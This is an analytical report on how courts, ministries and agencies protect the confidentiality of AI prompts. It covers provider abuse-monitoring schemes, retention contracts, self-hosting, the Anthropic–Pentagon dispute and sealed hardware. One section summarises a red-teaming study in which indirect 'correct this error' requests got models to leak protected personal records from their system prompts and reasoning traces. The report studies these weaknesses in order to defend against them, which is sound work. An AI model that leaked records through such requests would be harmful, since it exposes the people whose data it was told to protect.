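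Public institutions have another reason to object, because the provider can keep flagged conversations for more than 30 days. Documents from prosecutors and defence ministries are among the most likely to be flagged, so the provider could keep them longest.

Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the alternative, but most of those it named are large companies. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a security group for major US banks and other firms, helped define the requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who runs the center, as saying these included "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The announcement mentions the public sector but names no court or ministry. An American bank can reasonably be satisfied with its own account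 at Amazon, but a European foreign ministry also has to consider what the US government can demand from Amazon.

### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose the competition official's agency has built an assistant on OpenAI's API with zero retention and Private Safety Processing. She sends the assistant her draft merger decision and asks for the draft's weak points. The model answers, and OpenAI's classifiers score the exchange, as they would under any zero-retention contract.

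If a classifier refers the exchange for review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to storage that the agency rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the agency must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and the record's location, but no copy. Convective, which takes these details from OpenAI's implementation guide, adds that OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record if the agency has also enabled its own keys.

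Automated systems can then read related exchanges together. When they find a risk, the agency gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they use to decide whether to act against the account. The agency investigates using its own records and can appeal, sending OpenAI some of the text in support if it chooses. In practice, though, an agency that has lost its service might have to show OpenAI the official's prompts to get it back.

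Because of the sampling, a harmless merger draft can be stored. The agency would then hold the record, though the official might reasonably have thought that "zero retention" meant no record existed.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system stores the customer's prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud account. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy, according to Pogorelec. The customer encrypts them with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access. Europa Press reports that customers must keep them for 30 days, while The Stack wrote in September that customers could store them under their own retention policies. Both reports can be right if customers may lengthen the period but not shorten it.

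Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen passwords. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security staff retrieve the report from their storage or through the API and investigate. For customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its systems.

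Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in Anthropic's design, and the customer must turn on each one it needs. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud company bills for the storage and traffic.

The announcement also doesn't specify what Anthropic's staff learn from an alert. Alerts go directly to the customer, but Anthropic needs some signal to enforce its usage policy against a customer who ignores them. OpenAI is clearer about this.

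The table compares these systems with Anthropic's standard log and with Private Retention, a version of OpenAI's system that uses OpenAI's own storage.

| | Anthropic's 30-day log | EFS with all options on | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Anthropic; on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account | OpenAI |
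| What it contains | All prompts and outputs | All prompts and outputs | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Flagged and sampled exchanges |
| Keys | Provider's; eligible customers can add their own | Customer's | Customer can add its own | Customer's, according to OpenAI's August preview |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged text | No text; signal not specified | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity, unless the law requires human review |
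| Who investigates an alert | Approved reviewers | Customer | Customer | Customer |

In August, before either rollout, Gogia said that OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer, while Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate for itself. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

### When the institution holds the log

Both systems protect an institution from the provider's reviewers and from intruders at the provider, but they make the institution responsible for a new store of sensitive text. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act probably does not cover an abuse-monitoring log held by OpenAI, because the agency does not control it, but it probably does cover the same log in the agency's storage under the agency's own keys. If the merging companies go to court, they can ask for the agency's log in discovery. The agency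 could claim the deliberative process privilege, but only after finding, decrypting and sorting the records.

This improves public accountability, because officials who need to preserve an exchange have 30 days to copy it into their files. EFS should work better for this than OpenAI's system, whose flagged and sampled exchanges make a poor archive. Gogia warned that OpenAI's system was not a forensic record and that zero retention shifts investigation to the customer.

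That work also means that someone new has to read a judge's prompts when an alert concerns them. In several European countries this could be government staff, because a ministry or a government IT office runs the courts' computers. Judges in the German state of Hesse sued over such an arrangement, and in 2011 the Federal Court of Justice allowed it on condition that judges' representatives could help supervise it. A court that adopts either safety system would need a similar rule to keep the government from learning, through a security alert, how a judge is thinking about a case against it.

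Customer-controlled storage gives only partial protection against foreign states, because the customer usually rents it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American warrant could still reach the encrypted records, so a foreign ministry would do best to keep the keys on its own equipment. However, the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so the ministry must still let it use the keys.

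### Exceptions in OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's API customers must apply for zero retention, and those approved become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but still lets features store it. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States need approval for one of these two controls.

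Zero retention also does not cover every feature. OpenAI lists features that may store data even when an organisation has zero retention switched on, including saved conversations, uploaded files, searchable document collections and batches of requests that run later at a lower price. If the agency's programmers upload the merger file once so that staff can ask repeated questions about it, the file stays stored until they delete it. An official using the assistant cannot tell whether the programmers have done this.

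OpenAI stores some data only briefly. When a program asks it to work on a long answer in the background, OpenAI keeps the answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the program can collect it. It keeps spoken answers for an hour and encrypted caches of intermediate results for up to 24 hours. These periods matter little for most deliberations, though a court order could suspend deletion.

If the agency connects the assistant to an outside tool, such as a legal database, the tool provider's retention terms apply to whatever the assistant sends it. A question about a confidential merger could therefore remain in the database's search log even if OpenAI kept nothing.

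US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for it and keeps flagged images for manual review, regardless of the customer's contract. If a prosecutor or family court uploads such images as evidence, an outsider could therefore examine them. These offices should keep such images out of commercial services.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. Its terms describe two alternatives. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It may apply Safety Retention only if the change is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe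 risks.

The clause on Private Retention contains no such condition and no minimum notice period. Its exception for human review is also hard to reconcile with the August preview, in which OpenAI promised that its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys. Staff who cannot decrypt the text cannot review it, even when the law requires them to. A ministry negotiating a contract should ask OpenAI which statement applies to its account.

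Anthropic's ordinary terms contain a broad exception to zero retention. Under a zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic doesn't store prompts and outputs except when necessary to obey the law or "combat misuse or harm".

None of these terms hides network traffic. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that can be used to infer the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted packets a chatbot sends back. Several providers then added random padding to make the attack harder. An observer on a ministry's network might still see when its staff are using a service and how much.

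### Data clauses in US federal contracts

US agencies usually buy commercial software on the vendor's customary terms unless those terms conflict with federal law or the agency's needs. An agency that does not negotiate can therefore end up with the provider's standard retention.

The main federal rule on AI purchases concerns training. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and contracts, set it out in an April 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Agencies must include contract terms that permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public agency inputs and the resulting outputs without the agency's explicit consent. The rule applies to purchases put out to tender from about October 2025 and excludes national security systems.

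Anthropic's 30-day log would comply with that ban, since Anthropic doesn't train on enterprise data without permission. The memorandum doesn't set a maximum retention period for prompts, so each agency has to negotiate one. Many agencies haven't needed to negotiate at all, because in August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles contracts for the whole government, arranged for them to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. ChatGPT Enterprise stores chats indefinitely by default.

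In March 2026 the same agency proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that would repeat the training ban and require vendors to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. The lawful-use requirement could clash with the new safety systems. If OpenAI restricted a defence agency's account because of an alert, the agency could reply that the work was lawful, and OpenAI's staff would have seen only the alert's category and severity.

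Confidentiality is a reason to delete officials' prompts, but records law may require keeping them. The National Archives publishes model contract language that forbids contractors to destroy federal records except under the agency's retention schedule. A provider that erases an official's prompt after answering might breach this clause if the prompt counts as a record. An agency whose own software saves each exchange can avoid the problem by stating in the contract that its copy is the official one.

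### How a customer can check that a prompt is gone

Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible and thinks verification is the hard part. A customer can't search all of a provider's machines, but it can test part of what the provider promises.

The customer can start by checking its own settings. OpenAI lets an administrator set retention for the whole organisation and override it for a single project, including by switching the controls off. A contractor's test project could therefore be storing prompts while the organisation's main page shows zero retention. An administrator can check each project in a few minutes. She can also send a test request asking OpenAI to store the answer, then try to retrieve it. With zero retention on, OpenAI should ignore the instruction and the retrieval should fail. This tests the storage that features use, but not the abuse log.

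A customer can run a more thorough test by inventing a phrase that appears nowhere else, putting it in a prompt, waiting until the deletion period has passed and asking the provider for everything it holds on the account. In Europe, an individual official could make a similar request for her own personal data under data protection law. If the phrase comes back, the provider has broken its promise, but if it doesn't, the provider may have either deleted the text or failed to search the right system. OpenAI's research copies in the Times lawsuit show that a company can keep conversations in places its ordinary deletion process does not reach.

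An outside audit covers more systems but examines only samples, and the provider usually pays the auditor. A public institution can ask for the right to send its own auditor, and for a signed certificate when the provider deletes data at the end of a contract. A certificate doesn't prove deletion, but a false one would make it easier for the institution to sue.

Regulators sometimes discover retained data that customers could not have detected. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept written transcripts of what children said to its Alexa voice assistant after their parents had asked for deletion. A parent who checked the app would have seen that the recordings were gone. Amazon paid $25 million to settle the case.

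Encryption keys offer a better check. If the provider holds text only encrypted under the customer's key, the customer can destroy the key and make every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts this as a method of erasure under certain conditions. The customer's key service can also log each use of the key, so an institution could see when the monitoring software decrypted its records. But destroying the key does not affect text that the provider copied before encrypting it.

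To rule out such copies, a customer would need to know what software was running on the provider's machine when the prompt arrived. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes combining sealed hardware with remote attestation, in which a machine sends cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. He argues that this gives customers stronger and more easily audited guarantees than a policy can, and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are particularly difficult because providers change their software often, and someone outside the company must check that each new version still stores nothing.

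## Models run by the institution itself: militaries, ministries and sealed hardware

An institution that runs a model on hardware it controls (own hosting, or on-premise deployment) does not have to check whether a provider has deleted its prompts, because the provider never receives them. Armed forces have gone furthest in preventing model makers from accessing the models they use. The court record of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon describes what a provider can still see, log or change once its model runs on a government network.

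### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the internet. The model could read analysts' files but did not learn from them, so secrets could not reappear in another user's answer. In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of a newer model (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory runs the model on its own supercomputer, Venado.

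American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon decides who has access, but it does not strictly host the models itself, since cloud companies supply some of the machines.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic replied that it was contradictory to treat the company as a danger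 and Claude as essential. It refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

Judges have since reached opposite results under those laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set one designation aside as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed similar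 rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

### What the provider could see and change

The Pentagon's original justification was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin examined that claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The table lists the undisputed facts she relied on.

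| Power | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Read prompts | Anthropic's approved reviewers, under its retention terms | Anthropic cannot |
| Score prompts for risk | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Block a request in real time | Sometimes | No |
| Change the model | Anthropic can | Only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test first |
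| Switch the model off | Anthropic can | Anthropic cannot |
| Enforce usage limits | By contract and technically | By contract only |

Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, so it is one party's testimony rather than the result of an inspection. But the government, which runs the systems and had good reason to contradict him, did not do so, and its lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a March 17 declaration that the company's leaders might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of a tampered update, and the government then told Lin that live access was not its "true concern".

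An institution that runs a model itself may still let engineers work on it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) mentions engineers with security clearances who might work on a deployed model. Only the Pentagon could give them access, and it would supervise their work. This is a stronger safeguard than the digital escorts on Microsoft's cloud, though the engineers could still remember what they read.

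A provider can also learn about an operation without reading any prompts. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, which Trump had reportedly discussed with Grok a few weeks earlier. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use.

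Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two restrictions if the Pentagon called first for permission. Anthropic denies asking for any role in approving operations. If Michael is right, the call itself would have disclosed information, because an officer asking for an exception has to give some idea of what he is planning. A usage limit that depends on the supplier's consent therefore reduces secrecy even when the supplier cannot open the logs.

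OpenAI accepted different terms in the agreement for classified work that it announced at the end of February. It said that it would deploy only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve cleared employees. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but it does give OpenAI a way to notice a breach. Anthropic gave that up when it supplied a model it cannot observe. However, classifiers that a provider runs and updates have to process officials' prompts, so more people could read what a military planner writes under OpenAI's terms. Any institution that lets its supplier impose conditions on use faces the same choice between letting the supplier check compliance and keeping its prompts confidential.

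The appeals court in Washington was less worried about live access than about future versions of Claude. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had put aside the question of a kill switch and said the remaining concern was that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). All large AI models are unpredictable, as the government conceded in Lin's court.

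A tampered update threatens the quality of a model's advice more than it threatens confidentiality. A model on an isolated network might slant its answers, but it cannot send confidential plans to its maker. A model that its supplier cannot switch off would also have suited the International Criminal Court, though a cloud company could still cut off the machines it runs on.

### Insiders on the government's side

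When a model runs on a government network, its logs are kept there too. Anthropic's role in Claude Gov ends once it has supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The department, its contractors and its cloud companies then hold the saved prompts and risk scores, and their administrators are the people who could read them.

Some of the worst leaks of recent years came from insiders. Jack Teixeira, a young airman who worked on computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of secret documents to a chat group and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop. The soldier accused of betting on Maduro's removal also had inside information. Neither man needed an AI provider's logs, but a searchable history of what commanders asked an AI would be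 an obvious target for the next leaker.

Government bodies do not always trust each other with their prompts. From June 2024 the US Air Force ran NIPRGPT, a chatbot for military staff on the Pentagon's unclassified network. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its network over data security concerns, although both services belong to the same department. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT at the end of 2025, after the Pentagon had launched a shared platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini.

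When a ministry runs a court's computers, as in Hesse, the government itself may be able to read the court's chats. An institution can limit this risk by separating the people who maintain the machine from those who may read the chats, recording every time someone opens one, and deleting what records law does not require it to keep. An institution that hosts its own model can do all three without having to persuade a provider, but it has to find the staff.

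### Stuttgart, Brussels and Singapore

Civilian governments have mostly built a chat program of their own and then decided, separately, where the model behind it should run.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg has been developing an assistant called F13 for its civil servants since 2023, at first with models from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha. F13 summarises long papers, answers questions about a set of documents and helps to draft internal memos. In 2025 the state released the code so that other administrations could run F13 with a model of their choice. Anyone can read the code to see what logs the program is able to store, although each administration decides how to configure its own copy.

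GPT@JRC, a tool from the European Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, lets staff choose between open-weight models on the centre's own servers and OpenAI's models in a commercial cloud. The Commission later launched a similar tool, GPT@EC, for all its staff. The Commission also rules on large mergers, so an official might use the tool to draft a document about one. If she chooses an in-house model, her draft stays on the Commission's own servers, but if she chooses a more capable commercial model, it goes to a cloud company. A safer design would offer only the models suited to the document's classification.

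Singapore chose commercial models from the start. Its government software team, Open Government Products, built a writing and research assistant called Pair and planned to offer it to as many as 90,000 civil servants. The Straits Times reported in 2023 that the team had agreed with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service that Microsoft and OpenAI would not see confidential government information. This arrangement is closer to a zero-retention contract than to self-hosting. It gives officials stronger models than a small agency could run, but they depend on the companies to honour the agreement.

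### What own hosting costs

The hardware an institution needs depends mainly on the model's size, because the model has to fit into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, or one if the institution compresses the model slightly. A model with 9 billion parameters needs 18 gigabytes and fits on one 24-gigabyte card costing a few thousand dollars. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or at least two large data-centre GPUs. The biggest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters and need about a terabyte even when compressed, which just fits into a server with eight GPUs of 141 gigabytes each.

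Suppose such a server costs $300,000 and lasts four years, draws 10 kilowatts at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and needs two engineers at $150,000 each. The yearly cost is roughly

$75,000 + $17,500 + $300,000 = $392,500.

Microsoft priced its Copilot assistant at $30 per user per month in 2023, or $360 a year. At that price, the server costs less than licences once it has more than about 1,090 users, if it can serve that many. Three quarters of the server's cost is salaries, so cheaper chips would not lower that threshold much. A large ministry can justify the expense, but a small court probably can't unless it shares a server with other institutions and accepts shared administrators. No institution can run its own hardware for as little as the $1 per agency that the US government negotiated for ChatGPT Enterprise in 2025.

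### How far open-weight models lag

An institution that hosts its own model usually has to use an open-weight one, because few companies will install a closed model on a customer's hardware, as OpenAI did for Los Alamos. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It had earlier estimated a lag of six to twelve months for models small enough to run on a single high-end consumer GPU. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and are still some months behind.

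A model's Chinese origin can affect its answers even when the institution runs the model itself. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. This would matter more to a foreign ministry than to a land registry.

For some deliberative work, the lag hardly matters. Larooij and Graus, at the University of Amsterdam, used a small local model to look for deliberative sentences in the Clinton files. They ran Qwen3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one 24-gigabyte GPU and compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model. Agencies often can't send such files to an outside service because nobody has yet cleared them for release.

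The researchers tried eight prompts on each model. In the simplest, they just asked whether a sentence was deliberative. In the one that worked best on the small model, they asked it to decide first whether the sentence came before a decision and then whether it expressed an opinion, and they included five sentences that the simplest prompt had got wrong. The table gives the best result for each model, the local model's result with the simplest prompt, and the result of a text classifier (BERT) from earlier research, trained on sentences from the same files.

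| Method | Share of deliberative sentences found | Share of flagged sentences that were deliberative | F2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, simple question | 46% | 71% | 0.49 |
| Local model, steps and hard examples | 80% | 54% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple question | 81% | 55% | 0.74 |
| Trained classifier | 71% | 73% | 0.71 |

The F2 score combines the two shares but gives more weight to the first, because overlooking a passage that should stay secret does more harm than flagging a harmless one. With P for the share of flagged sentences that were deliberative and R for the share found,

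F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R).

The files contained 1,291 deliberative sentences, of which the small local model found about 1,033 and Gemini about 1,043. With the simple question, the local model found only about 590, so an agency that installs a small model and prompts it the way staff prompt ChatGPT would miss more than half. When the local model's first answer went to two more instances of the model for a majority vote, the share found fell to 40 percent, its lowest in any version.

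This result covers only one kind of task. The people who labelled the sentences judged each one without the rest of the document, and the files came from only two Clinton White House officials. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a budget model from 2025, much weaker than the best models available now. The result supports using small local models to sort, summarise and translate, where the answer is mostly in the text they are given.

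The gap between an institution's own model and the best commercial one matters more when officials want the model to notice something they have missed. An official who asks for the weak points of a 200-page draft merger decision needs a model that can follow a long economic argument and apply the case law well enough to find the step that fails. The companies' lawyers can check the decision with the best commercial model on the day it is published. If the official's model is six months behind, they may find a flaw it missed and raise it in court. The gap also matters when officers test a military plan against an intelligent enemy. The weaker model is good enough for explaining a term or shortening a memo, and most of the known queries from judges and ministers are of this kind.

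### Asking the model to keep a secret

A ministry that loads its files into a local assistant also has to stop the assistant from showing one division's papers to another. The simplest way is to write a confidentiality rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tests whether such a rule works on Apertus, an open model that Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing centre built partly to give public bodies an alternative to foreign providers.

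He put three invented personal records into the system prompt, one belonging to the logged-in user and two to other people. A rule forbade the model to pass on the other people's data, "not even partially, translated, summarised or in another format". He then posed as an ordinary user of services such as a hospital portal, a tax office and a social service, writing in the four Swiss national languages, Swiss German and English and using no technical tricks. The larger version of Apertus usually refused when he asked outright for someone else's details, but it usually supplied the true detail when he asked it to correct a false one. The table compares it with other open-weight models of a similar class.

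| Model | Leaked on a direct request | Leaked when asked to correct an error | The same, with a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0% | 66% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma still answered indirect questions, although it looks safe here. In 96 percent of cases, it correctly told the user whether the other person was older or younger than him, without printing a birth date that a filter could catch. Refusals can also reveal information. When Qwen3 32B reasoned before answering, it refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75 percent of the people who had one and 25 percent of those who did not. If a ministry's assistant answers questions about every merger except one, staff can infer that this merger is in trouble.

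Reasoning models can also leak confidential records in the intermediate steps they write before an answer, even when the answer leaves those records out. Otroshi Shahreza found that Olmo 3.1 32B rarely leaked protected data in its final answers but exposed it in half of its replies when the reasoning was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. An institution that logs reasoning alongside answers would copy confidential records into a file that a different set of people can open.

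Otroshi Shahreza deliberately gave the model no other protection, so his figures describe a badly designed system, not what every Swiss office would get. The program around the model should check what the user may read and give the model only those documents, because a model cannot reveal a draft it never received. Neither self-hosting nor a perfect zero-retention contract would prevent such leaks by itself.

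### Sealed hardware

Many institutions can't afford their own server, or want a stronger model than they can download. Confidential computing is meant to let them use someone else's machine without letting its operator read what they send. It protects text while the processor is working on it, which ordinary encryption does not.

The processor sets aside a sealed part of memory and encrypts everything it writes there with a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the chips that run the model. As the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. In a check called attestation, the user's device verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with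 the one it expects. The device sends the prompt only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, and it encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed software can read it.

With attestation, the merger official relies on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever read the code behind the fingerprint, rather than on the provider's employees to follow their rules. The check proves which program is running, but that program could still copy her draft to a log. Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles its devices' heavier AI requests, so that outsiders can inspect it. An iPhone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has publicly listed. This requirement also covers the frequent updates that OpenAI's Tetali named as an unsolved problem.

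Sealed hardware is only slightly slower. Researchers at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested Nvidia's H100 GPU in 2024 and found that sealing slowed typical requests by less than 7 percent, and large models hardly at all. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU, and large models spend most of their time computing inside it. Phala has an interest in a low figure, but a separate academic study in 2025 found a similar slowdown of 4 to 8 percent on GPUs.

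Sealed hardware is weakest against someone with physical access to it. In October 2025 academic teams in Europe and the United States published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the sealed memory of Intel and AMD server processors. Each used a device attached between the processor and its memory chips. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the other two teams spent less than $1,000. With TEE.fail, the researchers extracted signing keys and forged attestations, so that an unprotected machine could pass as a sealed one, including a sealed one with Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products protect against someone who can open the machine.

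That reply is fair about the products but leaves a problem for the customer, who wanted protection from the operator whose staff can open the machine. The attacks require physical access and some skill, so they are more practical for a bribed technician or an intelligence service with a warrant than for an ordinary hacker. An institution can reduce the risk by putting sealed machines in its own building. This keeps the provider's technicians away from the machines and makes it harder for the institution's own administrators to read a judge's prompts remotely.

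With sealed hardware, a government might order the provider to install software that can read prompts, rather than ask for stored ones. In 2016 the FBI obtained a similar order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but it dropped the case before an appeal could settle whether such orders are lawful. Attestation would make such an order harder to carry out in secret, because the altered program would have a different fingerprint and the ministry's computers would stop sending it prompts.

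## The US cyber agency's ChatGPT exception: how bans work in practice

The simplest way to keep prompts off a provider's machines is to forbid officials from sending them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends federal networks, blocked ChatGPT for its staff in 2025. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, obtained an exception and uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT.

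### What happened at CISA

Politico broke the story on January 27, 2026, citing four unnamed DHS officials. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises their account. Gottumukkala asked for permission to use ChatGPT soon after he joined the agency in May 2025, when DHS was blocking it for most employees. That summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version. None were classified, but they were marked "for official use only", which restricts sensitive information. Security sensors that look for government data leaving the network raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. They seem to have recorded the uploads without stopping them.

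Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had harmed security or broken the rules, and met Gottumukkala to go through the material. Department policy requires a decision on discipline after such an exposure, with penalties ranging from retraining to loss of a security clearance. Nobody has published the review's conclusions.

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, told MeriTalk, a government technology site, that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited", as Hansen reported. The agency also said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees had too. CISA disputes Politico's dates but not the uploads. If the agency is right, something other than new uploads by Gottumukkala set off the August alerts, and CISA does not seem to have explained what.

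Senator Grassley, who had questioned two judges about their staff's use of chatbots, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on February 5 (Grassley, 2026). He requested the uploaded documents, the unredacted review and the written scope of the exception, and he wanted to know whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. He asked for answers by February 19, but none seem to be public.

OpenAI may not have been able to delete Gottumukkala's chats permanently, because the preservation order in the New York Times lawsuit was in force that summer. If he used an ordinary consumer account, OpenAI would have had to keep the chats even if he deleted them the same day. DHS's "controls" might have included turning off training, but that would not have exempted the chats from the order.

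In late February DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) called the move the latest shake-up at the agency. A senior official praised his "remarkable job in a thankless task", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026). DHS did not link the move to ChatGPT, and Gottumukkala had other problems, including a reportedly failed polygraph test and an attempt to reassign CISA's chief information officer. His transfer is therefore weak evidence of how the department punishes a breach of its AI rules.

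DHS also had an approved alternative. In December 2024 it launched DHSChat, an internal chatbot configured to keep prompts inside federal networks, for about 19,000 headquarters employees. The *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, from the U.S. Coast Guard, which is also part of DHS, lists "for official use only" material among the data that Coast Guard members may enter into DHSChat. Gottumukkala could probably have put the same documents into DHSChat without breaking any rule, if CISA's staff had access to it by then.

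### From limits on information to limits on accounts

In 2023 DHS began letting employees use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with publicly available information, according to Boyce's (2024) announcement of DHSChat, *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*. By June 2025 a new department policy had barred employees from using commercial tools for work. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told Coast Guard members to use one of three government chatbots instead.

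The earlier DHS rule restricted a class of information, so employees had to judge each prompt themselves, whereas the later rule restricted a type of account, which a network filter can enforce. Other institutions have banned a single provider, usually DeepSeek, and a few have tried to ban AI from office machines altogether. The table lists examples and officials' stated reasons.

| Rule | What it restricts | Stated reason | Later change |
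|---|---|---|---|
| US House, June 2023: no free ChatGPT, limited use of the paid version | Type of account | The paid version's privacy features | House staff may now use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude |
| US Senate, 2023: chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data | Class of information | "Moderate" risk | Three tools approved for official Senate data in March 2026 |
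| US House, March 2024: no commercial Copilot | Type of account | Leaks to cloud services the House had not approved | 6,000 Copilot licences bought in 2025 |
| India's finance ministry, January 2025: no AI tools on office devices | AI altogether | Confidentiality of government documents | None reported |
| Taiwan and Australia, January and February 2025: no DeepSeek in government | One provider | National security and leakage of data | None reported |
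| European Parliament, February 2026: no built-in AI features on work devices | Features that may send data to the cloud | Unclear how much data leaves the device | Due to last until that is clear |

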